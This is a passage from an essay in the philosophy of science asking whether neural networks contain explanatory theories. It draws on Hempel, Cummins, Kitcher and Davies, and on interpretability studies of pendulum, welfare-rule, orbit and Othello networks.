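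Even strong agreement between networks would not settle what they agree about. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that there is no consensus on this, and points out that a representation depends on the inputs as well as the network. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that similar internal structures don't show that networks represent reality, because the networks may have learned the same spurious correlation. For instance, two networks might both group pictures of cows together because of the grass in the background.

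### From averages to single outputs

None of these regularities explains why a classifier labelled a particular mammogram dense. The Chinchilla formula predicts average loss over a large amount of text, so it gives the same value for any two models of one family with the same N and D, even if they predict different next words in a particular sentence. Similarly, two networks can match on nearly all neighbours and still label the same image differently.

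One result that Simon and colleagues cite does concern single outputs. Diffusion image generators start from random noise and gradually turn it into a picture. When researchers gave the same noise to generators with quite different architectures, trained on the same kind of data, the generators produced nearly identical pictures. So we can deduce roughly what one generator will produce from what another produced. But this doesn't explain why either picture shows what it does. For that we need the weights and the noise, or an account of how training on that data leads to that picture.

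### Laws as effects

In *"How Does It Work?" versus "What Are the Laws?"* (2000), the philosopher Robert Cummins argued that psychologists have many laws, which they usually call effects, but rarely use them to explain anything. The effects themselves need explaining. In the McGurk effect, for example, people who hear "ba" while watching someone's lips form "ga" often report hearing "da". A listener who is told that this was the McGurk effect learns that other people hear "da" too, but not why.

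Cummins thought that psychologists should mainly explain capacities, such as understanding speech, by showing how simpler capacities combine to produce them. Effects may be by-products of how a capacity works. For example, a machine that multiplies by repeated addition takes about twice as long to multiply by 24 as by 12. A machine that multiplies digit by digit, as children learn to do on paper, doesn't show this effect. The effect is useful evidence about which method a machine uses, but it doesn't explain how the machine multiplies.

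The Chinchilla formula looks a lot like an effect in this sense. If someone asks why Chinchilla's loss is about 1.94, the answer from the formula is that models of that size, trained on that much data, have about that loss. The formula also predicts how the loss would change with more data, which is the kind of information Woodward asks for in an explanation. But the McGurk effect provides this kind of information too, because if the lips had formed "ba", the listener would have heard "ba". Hempel would have accepted either as a covering law for a particular case and treated explaining the law as a separate task. Simon and colleagues seem to agree with Cummins that the law still needs explaining, since they want someone to explain the exponents.

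Cummins's argument applies less well to how such effects will eventually be explained. Psychologists don't have the equations by which brains learn, but the rule for training a network is a line of code. Deducing 2/η from that rule explains one law by another, as Newton did with Kepler's laws. The modular addition networks fit Cummins's picture better, because researchers explained how they add by splitting the task into simpler steps. Networks can be explained in either way, depending on what someone wants to explain.

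### Do explanations have to unify?

Philip Kitcher gave a different reason for wanting broad laws. In papers from 1981 and 1989, he argued that science explains by unifying, that is, by deriving many phenomena from a few patterns of argument. A pattern consists of sentences with blanks and instructions for filling them. Newton's mechanics supplies sentences about force and motion, and we fill the blanks with masses, positions and velocities. We can then use the same pattern to derive the orbits of planets, the paths of cannonballs and the tides.

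On Kitcher's account, a set of patterns unifies better the more phenomena it covers, the fewer patterns it contains, and the more strictly it limits what may go in the blanks. The last condition excludes patterns that cover everything because they require almost nothing. For example, "All F are G; this is F; so this is G" covers a vast range of arguments because any predicate can go in the blanks.

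In *ANNs and Unifying Explanations* (2022), Prasetya disputes the claim of Erasmus and colleagues that complexity never makes a phenomenon less explainable. They had defended it only for four other accounts of explanation, and Prasetya argues that complexity does matter on Kitcher's account. He finds that their own example, the mammogram classifier, meets only the condition about strictness, since only pixel values may fill the blanks. It fails on range because it classifies only breast tissue, and on economy because every weight counts as a premise. He concludes that the network is not explainable in Kitcher's sense unless someone can derive the weights from a smaller set of principles.

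Erasmus and Brunet (2022), in *Interpretability and Unification*, answer that an unimpressive explanation is still an explanation. A derivation that uses millions of weights may belong to a set that unifies poorly, but Kitcher's explanations are deductions, and a deduction with more premises is still a deduction. They also say that unification is a property of whole theories, not of single explanations. In their view, research on networks does unify, because methods such as gradient descent (the usual training procedure) apply to many networks. Engineers also use the ResNet-18 design for many other kinds of picture and can use decision trees to imitate many networks.

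The first part of this reply removes Kitcher's grounds for excluding the hexed salt and the flagpole whose height we deduce from its shadow. He denied that these valid deductions explain, because they don't belong to the set of arguments that best unifies our beliefs. If a deduction from a less unifying set still counts as an explanation, so does the deduction about hexed salt. Erasmus and Brunet can accept that, since it also counts as one under the DN model, but this defends the DN model without showing that a follower of Kitcher should agree.

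One weakness in Prasetya's argument is that he treats each weight as a separate premise pattern, yet lets masses and positions fill the blanks in Newton's pattern. If weights could fill blanks too, a single pattern, "multiply the inputs by the weights, add, and pass on the result if it is positive", would cover almost every step in the mammogram classifier and in many other networks. Kitcher wanted to reduce the number of *types* of fact that we must accept without explanation, and eleven million weights are arguably one type. The weights also follow from the training procedure, the random starting values and the training images, which are shorter to state than the weights themselves. Prasetya's objection about range is harder to answer for a single network, but it is weaker when the pattern covers all networks of the same general design.

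Freeborn (2026), in *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning*, thinks both sides went wrong by expecting one answer for all networks. He asks when a network's own model of its subject is unified, and argues that it usually isn't. The student's pendulum network is a patchwork in his sense. It consists of up to eleven straight segments, and the slope of one can't be used to predict the slope of the next. He says patchworks like this are common because a network has enough weights to fit its data in many ways, and because training by small adjustments produces local fixes before a general rule. Once the patchwork fits the training data, further training does little to replace it.

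Freeborn's example of a network that did replace it is one trained on modular addition. Early in training, the network has only memorised answers, so it gets the training examples right but does no better than chance on the rest. Much later, its accuracy on the other examples suddenly rises to nearly 100 per cent, by which time it uses the method with circles and angles. Freeborn says this was possible because the engineers added a penalty for large weights, which kept pushing the network towards simpler solutions, and because modular addition has a simple rule that the network could represent. He argues that neither condition is present for arithmetic in large language models, where researchers have found a "bag of heuristics", in which separate units respond to particular ranges of numbers. By the same reasoning, a penalty wouldn't be enough to unify the pendulum network, because ten bent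 lines can't form an exact square root.

Prasetya asked whether people can give a unifying explanation of a network's outputs, whereas Freeborn asks whether the network has a unified model inside it. In modular addition, we find both. One pattern of argument, with blanks for a and b, covers all 12,769 pairs of numbers on the 113-hour clock. If the network were a patchwork, we could still derive every output from its weights by one pattern, but that pattern would describe how networks calculate, not how the subject matter works.

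Freeborn calls his thesis "a tendency, not a universal law", and he names exceptions, such as networks with built-in physical symmetries. He doesn't say how often training produces a patchwork, so the tendency can't yet support an IS explanation of why a particular network is fragmented. Researchers can still test its implication that adding weights won't unify a network if nothing favours simpler solutions.

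## What would a theory inside a network have to contain?

The patchworks Freeborn describes can predict as well as a network with a general rule, at least within the training distribution. Good predictions therefore don't show that a network contains a theory, and anyone looking inside for one needs to know what would count as a theory.

Philosophers had already faced this problem with human speakers, who follow grammatical rules that most of them can't state. In 1965 Noam Chomsky suggested that speakers know these rules tacitly. W. V. Quine objected that many different sets of rules fit the same behaviour. If a speaker can't state any of them, what makes it true that one set guides her while the others merely fit her behaviour?

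Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, raises the same question about an image classifier that always tells cats from dogs. Its answers fit the rule that cats have pointed ears and dogs have floppy ones, but also the rule that cats have slit pupils and dogs have round ones. Its answer to a picture of a dog with floppy ears and slit pupils would show which rule fits better, but that rule would still only describe the classifier's behaviour.

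### One cause behind many outputs

In 1981 the philosopher Gareth Evans offered an answer using an invented language of 100 sentences. Each sentence joins one of ten names to one of ten predicates. For example, "a is F" means that John is bald. One theory of this language lists the meaning of each of the 100 sentences. Another gives a meaning to each name and predicate and adds a rule for combining them.

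The two theories assign the same meanings but suggest different things about how a speaker understands sentences. If she understands them through their parts, an injury that destroys her grasp of "a" will make her lose ten sentences at once. If she has learned each sentence separately, she could lose one and keep the other nine. *Theory of Meaning a Philosophical Project?* (Wright, 1986) describes Evans's view that speakers have dispositions to form beliefs about what sentences mean, and that the right theory depends on the causal structure of the physical states behind those dispositions.

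In 1990, Martin Davies developed this idea into conditions that a neural network could meet or fail. Budding explains them with an imagined network that completes sentences such as "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to ..." with "Paris" or "Berlin". The inputs and outputs must mean something, as these do. A single mechanism, which Davies calls a causal common factor, must produce "Paris" for every sentence about the Eiffel Tower, and another must produce "Berlin" for every sentence about the Brandenburg Gate. All the sentences about the Eiffel Tower must also share an input property that triggers the mechanism for "Paris".

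A network that had memorised every sentence with its answer could behave exactly like one that used a common factor for all the Eiffel Tower sentences. To tell them apart, we have to interfere with them. Altering the common factor changes the answers to all those sentences, while altering one memorised pair changes only one answer. Davies calls having such a common factor tacit knowledge, though Budding leaves open whether it should be called knowledge.

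Davies thought that the usual kind of network would fail the shared-property condition. Such a network represents a word by a pattern of activity across many units, and the pattern varies with the context. The patterns for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee" may have no exact feature in common. Budding replies that language models don't need an exact common feature. They turn each word into a list of numbers, and words with similar meanings get similar lists, so related inputs can engage the same mechanism without being identical. She cites an experiment in which an edit to one stored fact carried over to paraphrases of that fact.

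Similarity between inputs is only indirect evidence that a network processes them through the same mechanism, which is what matters. The Eiffel Tower and the Brandenburg Gate are both landmarks in European capitals, so their lists of numbers should be fairly similar, yet they require different answers.

### Six conditions and how to test them

A common factor is not yet a theory. A network could have one for each of a thousand landmarks and still contain nothing more general than a thousand addresses. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed further conditions, mostly separately. Put together, they give this list:

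| Condition | Test |
|---|---|
| Internal states stand for kinds or quantities | Read the quantity off the state, erase it, and replace it with the state from another case |
| General relations connect these states | Check that one calculation links them for many inputs, including new ones |
| One structure lies behind many outputs | Alter it and see whether all the related outputs change and the others stay the same |
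| The states are linked to data | Change what the instruments record and see whether the state follows |
| The relations have limits of application | Look for something that marks where they stop holding |
| The states can be wrong | Find a case in which a state has a value that differs from the true one |

The tests in the first row come from Jacqueline Harding, whose criteria Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt. For a pattern of activity h to stand for a property Z of the input, it must meet three conditions. First, there must be enough mutual information between h and Z, meaning that knowing h reduces our uncertainty about Z. Second, the network must use this information, so its performance should suffer if we remove it. Third, it must be possible for h to misrepresent Z. If we copy h from an input that has Z into the processing of one that doesn't, the network should become more likely to treat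 the second input as if it had Z.

The last test matters because a correlation could otherwise pass for a representation. A thermometer can misrepresent a room's temperature, for instance if someone breathes on it. If nothing could count as misrepresentation by a state in a network, it would be hard to see what the state represented.

### Three networks with the same answers

Imagine three networks whose predictions agree to within a few hundredths of a second for every pendulum in the student's laboratory.

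The lookup network stores her 400 readings. Given a new length, it finds the nearest stored length and returns the period recorded for it. The segment network is the one she trained, with its chain of up to eleven straight lines. The root network has units that can divide and take square roots, and it returns 2π√(x/q), where x is the length and q is a number inside the network, equal to 9.81.

We can see the differences by altering each network. Changing one stored period in the lookup network from 2.0 to 3.0 seconds affects only the predictions for pendulums within a few millimetres of that length. In the segment network, suppose one unit bends the line at 0.8 metres and outputs zero for anything shorter. Removing it raises the predicted period by about 0.03 seconds for a one-metre pendulum and about 0.17 seconds for a two-metre pendulum. The unit thus contributes to many predictions, but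 nothing special happens to real pendulums at 0.8 metres.

Changing q in the root network from 9.81 to 1.62 multiplies every predicted period by 2.46. The network then predicts 4.9 seconds for a one-metre pendulum and 3.5 seconds for a half-metre one, which are the periods they would have on the Moon.

The root network hasn't passed Harding's tests, so we can't conclude that q stands for gravity. Both gravity and q were constant in the laboratory, so the mutual information between them is zero. We could equally well say that the network multiplies √x by 2.006 and that we split this number into 2π/√9.81 ourselves.

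The student could settle the matter by training the root network on pendulums from places with different gravity and giving it a second input, the distance a dropped stone falls in half a second. That distance is 1.23 metres on Earth and 0.20 metres on the Moon, and multiplying it by 8 gives g. Suppose the network learns to calculate q in this way. Then q varies with gravity, and holding it fixed makes the predictions worse. Copying the Moon's q into the calculation for a pendulum on Earth changes the predicted period from 2.0 to 4.9 seconds. The network can also misrepresent gravity. If somebody drops the stone through water, it falls more slowly, so q is too low and the predicted period is too long.

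The three networks then compare as follows:

| Condition | Lookup | Segment | Root, with the stone |
|---|---|---|---|
| States for quantities | Length and period | Length and period | Length, gravity and period |
| General relations | "Use the nearest entry", which would suit any table | Up to eleven, each for a range of lengths | One for all lengths |
| One structure behind many outputs | No | In part | Yes |
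| Link to data | Length | Length | Length and the stone's fall |
| Limits of application | None | None | None |
| What can be wrong | Single readings | The slope over a range | The value of gravity, and the formula |

None of the three networks contains anything that marks the limits of where it works. For a ten-metre pendulum, the lookup network returns the period of the longest pendulum it has stored, 2.8 seconds, which is less than half the true figure. The segment network's answer is too high, and the root network's is right. But the root network also returns 2.0 seconds for a one-metre pendulum released from the horizontal, when the true period is about 2.4. It has no state that represents the width of the swing, so nothing in it could show that its rule has stopped working.

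The pendulum formula doesn't include its limits of application either, and physicists still call it a law. If we require those limits, we are asking for a theory behind the law, such as Newton's mechanics. The root network has what Overton would call a model of pendulums, without the theory that justifies it.

These networks are extreme cases. A real network might calculate a square root for most lengths and store a few odd readings separately, or have a state that follows gravity closely in some places and loosely in others. Such a network would only partly meet several of the conditions. Davies's condition is also a matter of degree in practice, because altering a real network rarely changes all the intended outputs and no others.

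### Do the statements have to be inside?

Many people would say that even the root network contains no theory, because a theory consists of statements. Holmberg requires a falsifiable theory from which people can deduce predictions. Fodor and Pylyshyn defended the older view that thinking works by manipulating symbols. They pointed out that connectionists, who model thought with neural networks, wanted to produce intelligent behaviour without "storing, retrieving, or otherwise operating on structured symbolic expressions".

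This matters for DN explanation because only statements can entail anything. The number 9.81 on a chip entails nothing about pendulums. If the explanans must be inside the network, none of the three networks has one.

But Hempel and Oppenheim didn't say where the statements had to be. No planet contains a statement of Kepler's laws, and astronomers can still explain its orbit by them. Someone who has examined the root network can write the statements herself:

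```
L  For every length x and every value of q, the network
   returns 2π√(x/q).
C  On this occasion x = 1.00 and q = 9.81.
---------------------------------------------------------
E  On this occasion the network returns 2.0.
```

This explains the output with far fewer premises than a list of weights would. If she also has reason to think that q stands for gravity, she can replace "the network returns" with "a pendulum takes", and q with g. She then has the physicist's explanation of the period. She got the new L from the network, but whether it is true depends on pendulums, so she has to test it on them.

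She can do something similar with the segment network. For lengths x between 0.8 and 1.0 metres, it returns about 0.95 + 1.06x seconds, and real pendulums in the laboratory take very nearly that long. The translated statement covers pendulums that nobody has timed, and we can deduce from Newton's mechanics that it is nearly true. Hempel allowed narrow laws and approximate explanations, so he might have accepted this one, however poor. The lookup network gives her little more than the 400 readings, each stretched to cover a few millimetres on either side, which is close to the kind of summary he refused to call a law.

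Accepting tacit structure therefore leaves room for covering-law explanations, provided that people can describe the structure. Budding mentions that a network might contain structures that guide its behaviour but that nobody could describe in meaningful terms, even in principle. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term "alien concepts" for concepts that a network uses but humans could never grasp. They conjecture that most of what matters in a network's behaviour is within human understanding, but acknowledge that they offer no argument for this. If they are wrong, we could still deduce outputs from the weights, but we couldn't translate the premises into claims about the world.

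### Explanations that are already there

Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose an "Explanatory View" of machine learning, in which the steps a generalising network uses to calculate its output are an implicit explanation of that output. On this view, researchers who study these steps are extracting an explanation that already exists. Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast this with an older view, in which a network is like an oracle that gives predictions without reasons, and people can trust it only because of its record or what they know about its training.

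Their reason is that a network can generalise only by using structure in its training data, and they define structure as compressibility. They also use the example of a pendulum, whose positions we can reproduce from an equation and its starting conditions instead of storing a long record of them. The imagined networks fit this idea well. The lookup network stores 800 numbers and the segment network stores 31, while the root network needs only q (or the factor of 8 that produces it) and a few constants.

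Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that compression isn't enough for an explanation. A zip file, for example, is shorter than the original but usually no easier to understand. They also grant that some networks have memorised answers or rely on collections of faulty heuristics, in which case the steps inside them may not explain anything interesting.

They want researchers to look for causes and mechanisms, and they contrast this with explaining by laws. "The rod got longer because all metals expand when heated" cites a law but leaves out the mechanism, which is that the atoms vibrate more and move further apart. They are asking for more than a covering law, but their standard still includes the deduction that the DN model requires, because they also want an explanation to be detailed enough to turn into a working program. Anyone who has such a program can deduce an output from it for each input,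 which is all that L does for the root network.

To argue that networks represent the real world, Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt the "no miracles" argument, which philosophers use to defend belief in unobservable things such as electrons. Scientific theories make accurate new predictions, which would be a miracle if the theories were far from the truth. Neural networks also make accurate new predictions, so their internal states probably correspond, at least roughly, to things and laws in the world.

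The pendulum networks show where this argument is weak. All three succeed equally well in the laboratory, but only one has a state for gravity. The success of the other two is no miracle, because the test pendulums came from the same population as the training pendulums. Budding describes a real example, which Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues reported in 2019. An image classifier recognised horses reliably by relying on a watermark that appeared on all the horse pictures in the training data. The test pictures had the same watermark, so nobody noticed. Success on cases unlike the training data would be much better evidence, which is presumably why philosophers who defend belief in electrons put so much weight on *new* predictions.

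### Is the whole model a theory?

Some researchers treat a trained network as a theory in its own right, whatever is inside it, though linguists disagree sharply about this. In 2022 Marco Baroni proposed treating an untrained architecture as a general theory of which grammars are possible. The same architecture trained on English would then be a grammar of English, because it predicts which sentences speakers will accept. Steven Piantadosi argued in 2023 that large language models are better theories of language than those in Chomsky's tradition. Roni Katzir replied that the models are poor theories of human language, partly because they don't distinguish ungrammatical sentences from merely unlikely ones.

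Neuroscientists have a similar habit. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, examined how researchers argue from a network that matches human behaviour or brain scans to a claim about the brain. Put formally, the argument is:

1. If a model correlates with human data, it does what humans do.
2. This model correlates with human data.
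3. So this model does what humans do.

The argument is valid, but Guest and Martin think that nobody really believes its first premise. If researchers did, they would also have to accept that a model which does *not* do what humans do can't correlate with human data. Yet image classifiers make mistakes that no human would, such as calling an obvious panda a gibbon after invisible changes to the picture. Researchers who see this usually conclude that the network needs adjusting, and go on citing the correlation. They can reasonably believe the converse, that a model which does what humans do will correlate with human data. But that premise and the correlation don't imply anything about how the brain works, because very different mechanisms can produce the same outputs, as they do in the pendulum networks.

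This objection is about mechanisms. A linguist could avoid it by claiming much less, for example that "English speakers accept the sentences that this model scores above a certain level". Experiments could refute this general statement, and one can combine it with a particular fact, the model's score for a sentence, to deduce whether speakers will accept that sentence. It has the same form as the premise about the atmosphere that Beisbart drew from a weather network. Treating a whole model as a theory could therefore still allow a DN explanation, if the statement is true and lawlike. But the linguist would not know which features of English, or of the people who speak it, make the statement true.

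### Theories without sentences

Paul Churchland wanted to drop altogether the requirement that a theory contain statements. In *On the nature of theories* (1989), he argued that a person's theory of the world is a configuration of the connections in her brain, which correspond to the weights of an artificial network. He applied the same approach to understanding in *On the Nature of Explanation* (1995).

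One of Churchland's examples was a network that distinguishes the sonar echoes of undersea mines from those of rocks. The activity of its hidden units (those between input and output) places each echo at a point in an abstract space. Training divides this space into a region for mines and a region for rocks, each with a typical point, or prototype. When a new echo activates a pattern near the prototype for mines, the network classifies it as a mine. He thought that people understand things this way too. Someone who sees a chandelier swinging and recognises it as a pendulum immediately has a rich set of expectations about it, without deducing them.

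Churchland's account is quite plausible as a description of what happens in people's heads, since hardly anyone who understands why a chandelier swings could produce a derivation. But Hempel was describing what makes an argument an explanation, and did not claim that people perform a deduction whenever they understand something, so they could both be right. Churchland's account also distinguishes explaining from classifying less well than Hempel's does. Recognising an echo as a mine's tells the crew what to expect, but doesn't explain why mines give echoes of that sort.

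Identifying theories with weights has another problem. All three pendulum networks would contain theories, including the one that only stores readings, and the two equivalent settings of the two-unit network would be different theories. A follower of Churchland could answer that a theory is the way the weights divide up the space of activity, rather than the weights themselves. That view would be close to Davies's, since people can describe such divisions and use the descriptions in deductions.

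William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon drew a more radical conclusion from the way networks store information. In everyday life, people explain actions by citing particular beliefs. Suppose Alice believes that she can send e-mail from her office and also that she can meet her assistant there, and she wants to do both. We can ask which belief made her go to the office this morning. To answer, we have to assume that the two beliefs are separate and that one can cause her to go without the other.

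In 1990 the three philosophers described a small network trained to judge sixteen sentences true or false, such as "Dogs have fur". They then trained a second network on the same sentences and one more, and its weights differed throughout from those of the first. They could find no part of either network that stored only "Dogs have fur", because every weight helped to store everything. They concluded that if human memory works like this, people have no beliefs of the kind everyday psychology cites. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, resists this conclusion but accepts that everyday psychology is meant to describe the inner causes of behaviour.

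The argument is a problem for the shorter explanations, in which we cite one internal state and ignore the rest. If no state is separate, "q = 9.81" describes nothing in the network. Deductions from the full list of weights are unaffected, because they don't refer to separate beliefs.

But things stored in the same weights can sometimes still be separated. The network that learned modular addition spreads its work over many units, yet Nanda and colleagues could pick out its circles and say what each contributes to the answer. Ramsey, Stich and Garon looked for separate weights or units, whereas the separate parts of this network are patterns that run through all its weights and units.

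## Do trained networks contain such theories?

The easiest way to find out whether a network has learned a theory is to train it on data generated from a known theory. Researchers have done this with a welfare rule, Newton's law of gravitation and the rules of a board game.

### Six conditions for a welfare payment

In 1993 Trevor Bench-Capon, a researcher in AI and law, invented a welfare payment for pensioners who visit a spouse in hospital. An applicant must meet all six of these conditions:

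1. She is at least 60, or he is at least 65.
2. The applicant has paid at least four of the last five contributions.
3. The applicant is the patient's spouse.
4. The applicant is not absent from the UK.
5. The applicant has less than £3,000 in capital.
6. The applicant lives less than 50 miles from the hospital if the patient is staying there, or at least 50 miles away if the patient is an out-patient.

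Bench-Capon trained small networks on 2,400 computer-generated applicants, adding 52 irrelevant facts about each. The networks judged about 99 per cent of new applicants correctly but hadn't properly learned the first and last conditions. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021) repeated the experiment with modern methods in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* and got much the same result.

The networks could do so well because the ineligible applicants failed 4.1 conditions on average. The computer chose one condition for each of them to fail and filled in the other facts mostly at random. Only about 1.4 per cent of applicants with entirely random facts meet conditions 2 to 5, so a network can ignore age and distance and still hardly ever approve an ineligible applicant.

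Steging and colleagues wrote tests in which every applicant met the other five conditions, so that either age or distance alone decided the case. Following Bench-Capon, they also trained networks on ineligible applicants who failed exactly one condition. Networks with one layer of hidden units had these average accuracies:

| Training data | Ordinary cases | Only age in doubt | Only distance in doubt |
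|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 applicants, ineligible ones failing one or more conditions | 99% | 52% | 50% |
| 50,000 of the same kind | 99.8% | 60% | 64% |
| 2,400 applicants, ineligible ones failing exactly one | 96% | 86% | 86% |
| 50,000 of the same kind | 99.6% | 98.5% | 97% |

Half the applicants in the distance test are eligible, so a network would score 50 per cent by approving everyone. The networks in the first row approved nearly everyone. They were not following the rule, under which someone who lives 80 miles from an in-patient gets nothing.

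Changing the training data largely fixed the problem, but this took many cases and someone who knew the rule to produce them. Bench-Capon's retrained networks began approving women at about 45 and men at about 50, whereas with 50,000 cases the thresholds were at the right ages. Even then, the scores show only that the networks' answers fit the rule. Steging and colleagues didn't look inside the networks for a single structure that handles age in every case, and a large collection of narrower rules could have scored just as well.

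Steging and colleagues found the same gap with a real law. Under Dutch tort law, ten yes-or-no facts determine whether someone must repair the damage they caused, which gives 1,024 possible cases. Networks trained on about a third of these cases classified at least 96 per cent of all 1,024 correctly. One of the law's conditions is that the act can be imputed to the person. When only this condition failed, the networks usually still predicted a duty to repair the damage. The paper puts the error rate at 87.5 per cent, although the accuracies it reports imply a rate between a half and three quarters.

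### Orbits without a law of gravity

Newton derived Kepler's elliptical orbits from a force. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that had learned to predict orbits had also learned that force.

They simulated ten million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and recorded the positions of the planets and their star at regular intervals. Each coordinate ran from −50 to 50 astronomical units (one unit is the Earth's distance from the Sun). They divided this range into 7,000 bins, treated each bin as a token, and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next token. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

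In Newton's law, the force between a planet of mass m1 and a star of mass m2 at distance r is

F = G·m1·m2/r²

where G is a constant. To test for this law, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network, which means that they continued its training on a small set of new examples. They reasoned that a network that already worked with forces should need only a few examples to predict the rest. They first gave it 1 per cent of the true forces in our own solar system, and its predictions for the other 99 per cent were poor.

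Next they fine-tuned it to predict the size of the force in 10,000 simulated systems and used symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. For one sample of systems, the search returned

F ∝ (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) · 1/(1/r + m2)

The search found a different formula for each of the other four samples. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m1)), which doesn't include distance. The simulated planets had at most a thousandth of the Sun's mass, so with masses measured in Suns this formula gives practically the same force, 0.54, for every planet. The search was capable of finding the right answer, because it returned Newton's law for all five samples when the researchers replaced the network with a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

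Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. A weaker conclusion is safer. Symbolic regression always returns some formula, so five strange formulas may only mean that no short formula fits the network's answers.

In a broader test that didn't depend on formulas, the researchers fine-tuned the network separately on 100 small data sets, each built from a different quantity they had calculated from the state of a solar system. Unlike someone reasoning from Newton's mechanics, the resulting networks often made similar predictions for systems in very different states, and different predictions for systems in nearly the same state.

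### Does the test destroy the evidence?

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it might damage what the researchers are looking for. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that this happened in the orbit experiment. They repeated it without changing the weights, and trained a linear probe to predict the force. The probe computes a weighted sum of the activity in one layer. On 50 sets of orbits unlike those in the training data, its predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces, compared with 0.05 for the fine-tuned network. A probe that used only the raw positions reached 0.45, so the network's processing must have made the force easier to predict.

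Internò and colleagues also found that a planet's speed and distance were harder to read from the network after fine-tuning, while the star's mass was not. They attribute this to fine-tuning data in which every star had the same mass. That explanation fits the test on our solar system, which has one star. But Vafa and colleagues report using stars of 0.5 to 5 solar masses in their larger test, and Newton's law didn't appear there either.

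Fine-tuning can also give a false positive, by teaching a network the quantity that the test is meant to detect. In a simulation of a supernova, the networks predicted the next state badly, and linear probes found almost no trace of the gas's internal energy. After fine-tuning, the correlation between predicted and true energy was 0.71.

When Internò and colleagues applied symbolic regression to their orbit probe, they got a formula of the form

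F ≈ P(r, m2) + 1/r²

where P stands for a leftover expression. They count this as recovering the inverse-square law. But Newton's law multiplies 1/r² by the masses, whereas here the star's mass appears only in the leftover expression. At best the network encodes part of the law.

### Decoding a quantity and showing that the network uses it

A successful probe shows that people can calculate a quantity from a network's activity, but not that the network itself uses that quantity. For example, the student's ordinary pendulum network has only had data from one laboratory and has no information about the Moon. Yet a linear probe could decode each pendulum's period on the Moon almost perfectly from the network's activity, because that period is always 2.46 times the period on Earth.

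Harding's tests, erasing the information and replacing it, address this problem. Internò and colleagues used neither test, so they showed only that the force is decodable. Their result is compatible with that of Vafa and colleagues, who tested what the network relies on when it learns something new. The original network might well have contained information about forces that it did not use in later training.

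In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of the failure in how Vafa's group had trained the network. Each of the 7,000 bins began as a random list of numbers, so nothing indicated that bins 3,000 and 3,001 were adjacent. Even after training, a linear probe recovered the bins' true coordinates with an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a blur. Such inaccurate positions make it hard for the network to calculate 1/r².

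Liu and colleagues trained new networks on exact coordinates instead of bins. At first, small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off, but adding random noise to the training inputs largely fixed this. The networks learned Newton's forces only after the researchers also limited how many past positions each network could use.

Newton's mechanics needs only two. If a planet is at position x now and was at x₋ one short interval Δt ago, its next position is approximately

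x₊ ≈ 2x − x₋ + a·Δt²

where a is the acceleration due to gravity. In the units of this experiment, a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 might have a horizontal coordinate of 0.980 at one moment and 1.000 at the next, 0.2 time units later. Without gravity it would continue to 1.020. Gravity contributes −1 × 0.04, so it returns to 0.980, which is correct to three decimal places.

The number of past positions made a large difference to what linear probes could decode:

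| Positions available | Force (R²) | Shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

Liu and colleagues infer that the network given 100 past positions fits an ellipse to them and continues it, as Kepler might have, while the network given two calculates forces. The networks with longer histories were also more accurate over long stretches, so someone judging by accuracy would have picked Kepler's theory over Newton's.

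Kepler's laws are still laws, although they don't explain how an apple falls. If a network fits ellipses to many different orbits, it has quantities (the axes of the ellipse) and a general relation between them and the planet's path. A covering-law explanation of the planet's next position could use both the quantities and the relation.

The force result also warrants caution. Rearranging the formula for x₊ gives the acceleration as a weighted sum of three successive positions, so a probe might find the force in any network that keeps two positions and accurately predicts the third, whatever method it uses. Liu and colleagues didn't test whether altering the force inside the network would bend the predicted path accordingly. Their simulated sun also always had the same mass, so the network had no chance to learn how force depends on the sun's mass, just as the student's network had no chance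 to learn about gravity.

### Changing the board inside a network

The best evidence that trained networks use such theories comes from Othello, a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's own discs. The trapped discs then change colour.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. The data listed only the squares played, without the board or the rules. In new games, the network's top choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. To test whether it had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without the quarter of all possible games that begin with one particular opening move. Its top choice was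 still illegal only 0.02 per cent of the time.

A probe with a hidden layer classified each square as black, white or empty with an error rate as low as 1.7 per cent, compared with about 26 per cent for an untrained network. Linear probes did badly until Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, labelled the discs "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". The network represents which discs belong to the player about to move and which to the opponent, and with the new labels a linear probe got 99.6 per cent of squares right. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe works even on an Othello-GPT with a single layer.

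Both teams then altered the network's internal representation of the board. To turn a disc from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added the pattern that their probe associated with "mine" to the activity in each layer. They compared the network's top choices with the legal moves on the altered board. The alteration reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.7 to 0.1. The more complicated method that Li and colleagues had used averaged 0.12 errors, and it worked even for boards that could never arise in a legal game.

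Othello-GPT thus passes the test that was never run on the orbit networks. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats these experiments as confirming that the board state has a causal role. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise presents the network as keeping an internal model of the board, not merely exploiting superficial statistics.

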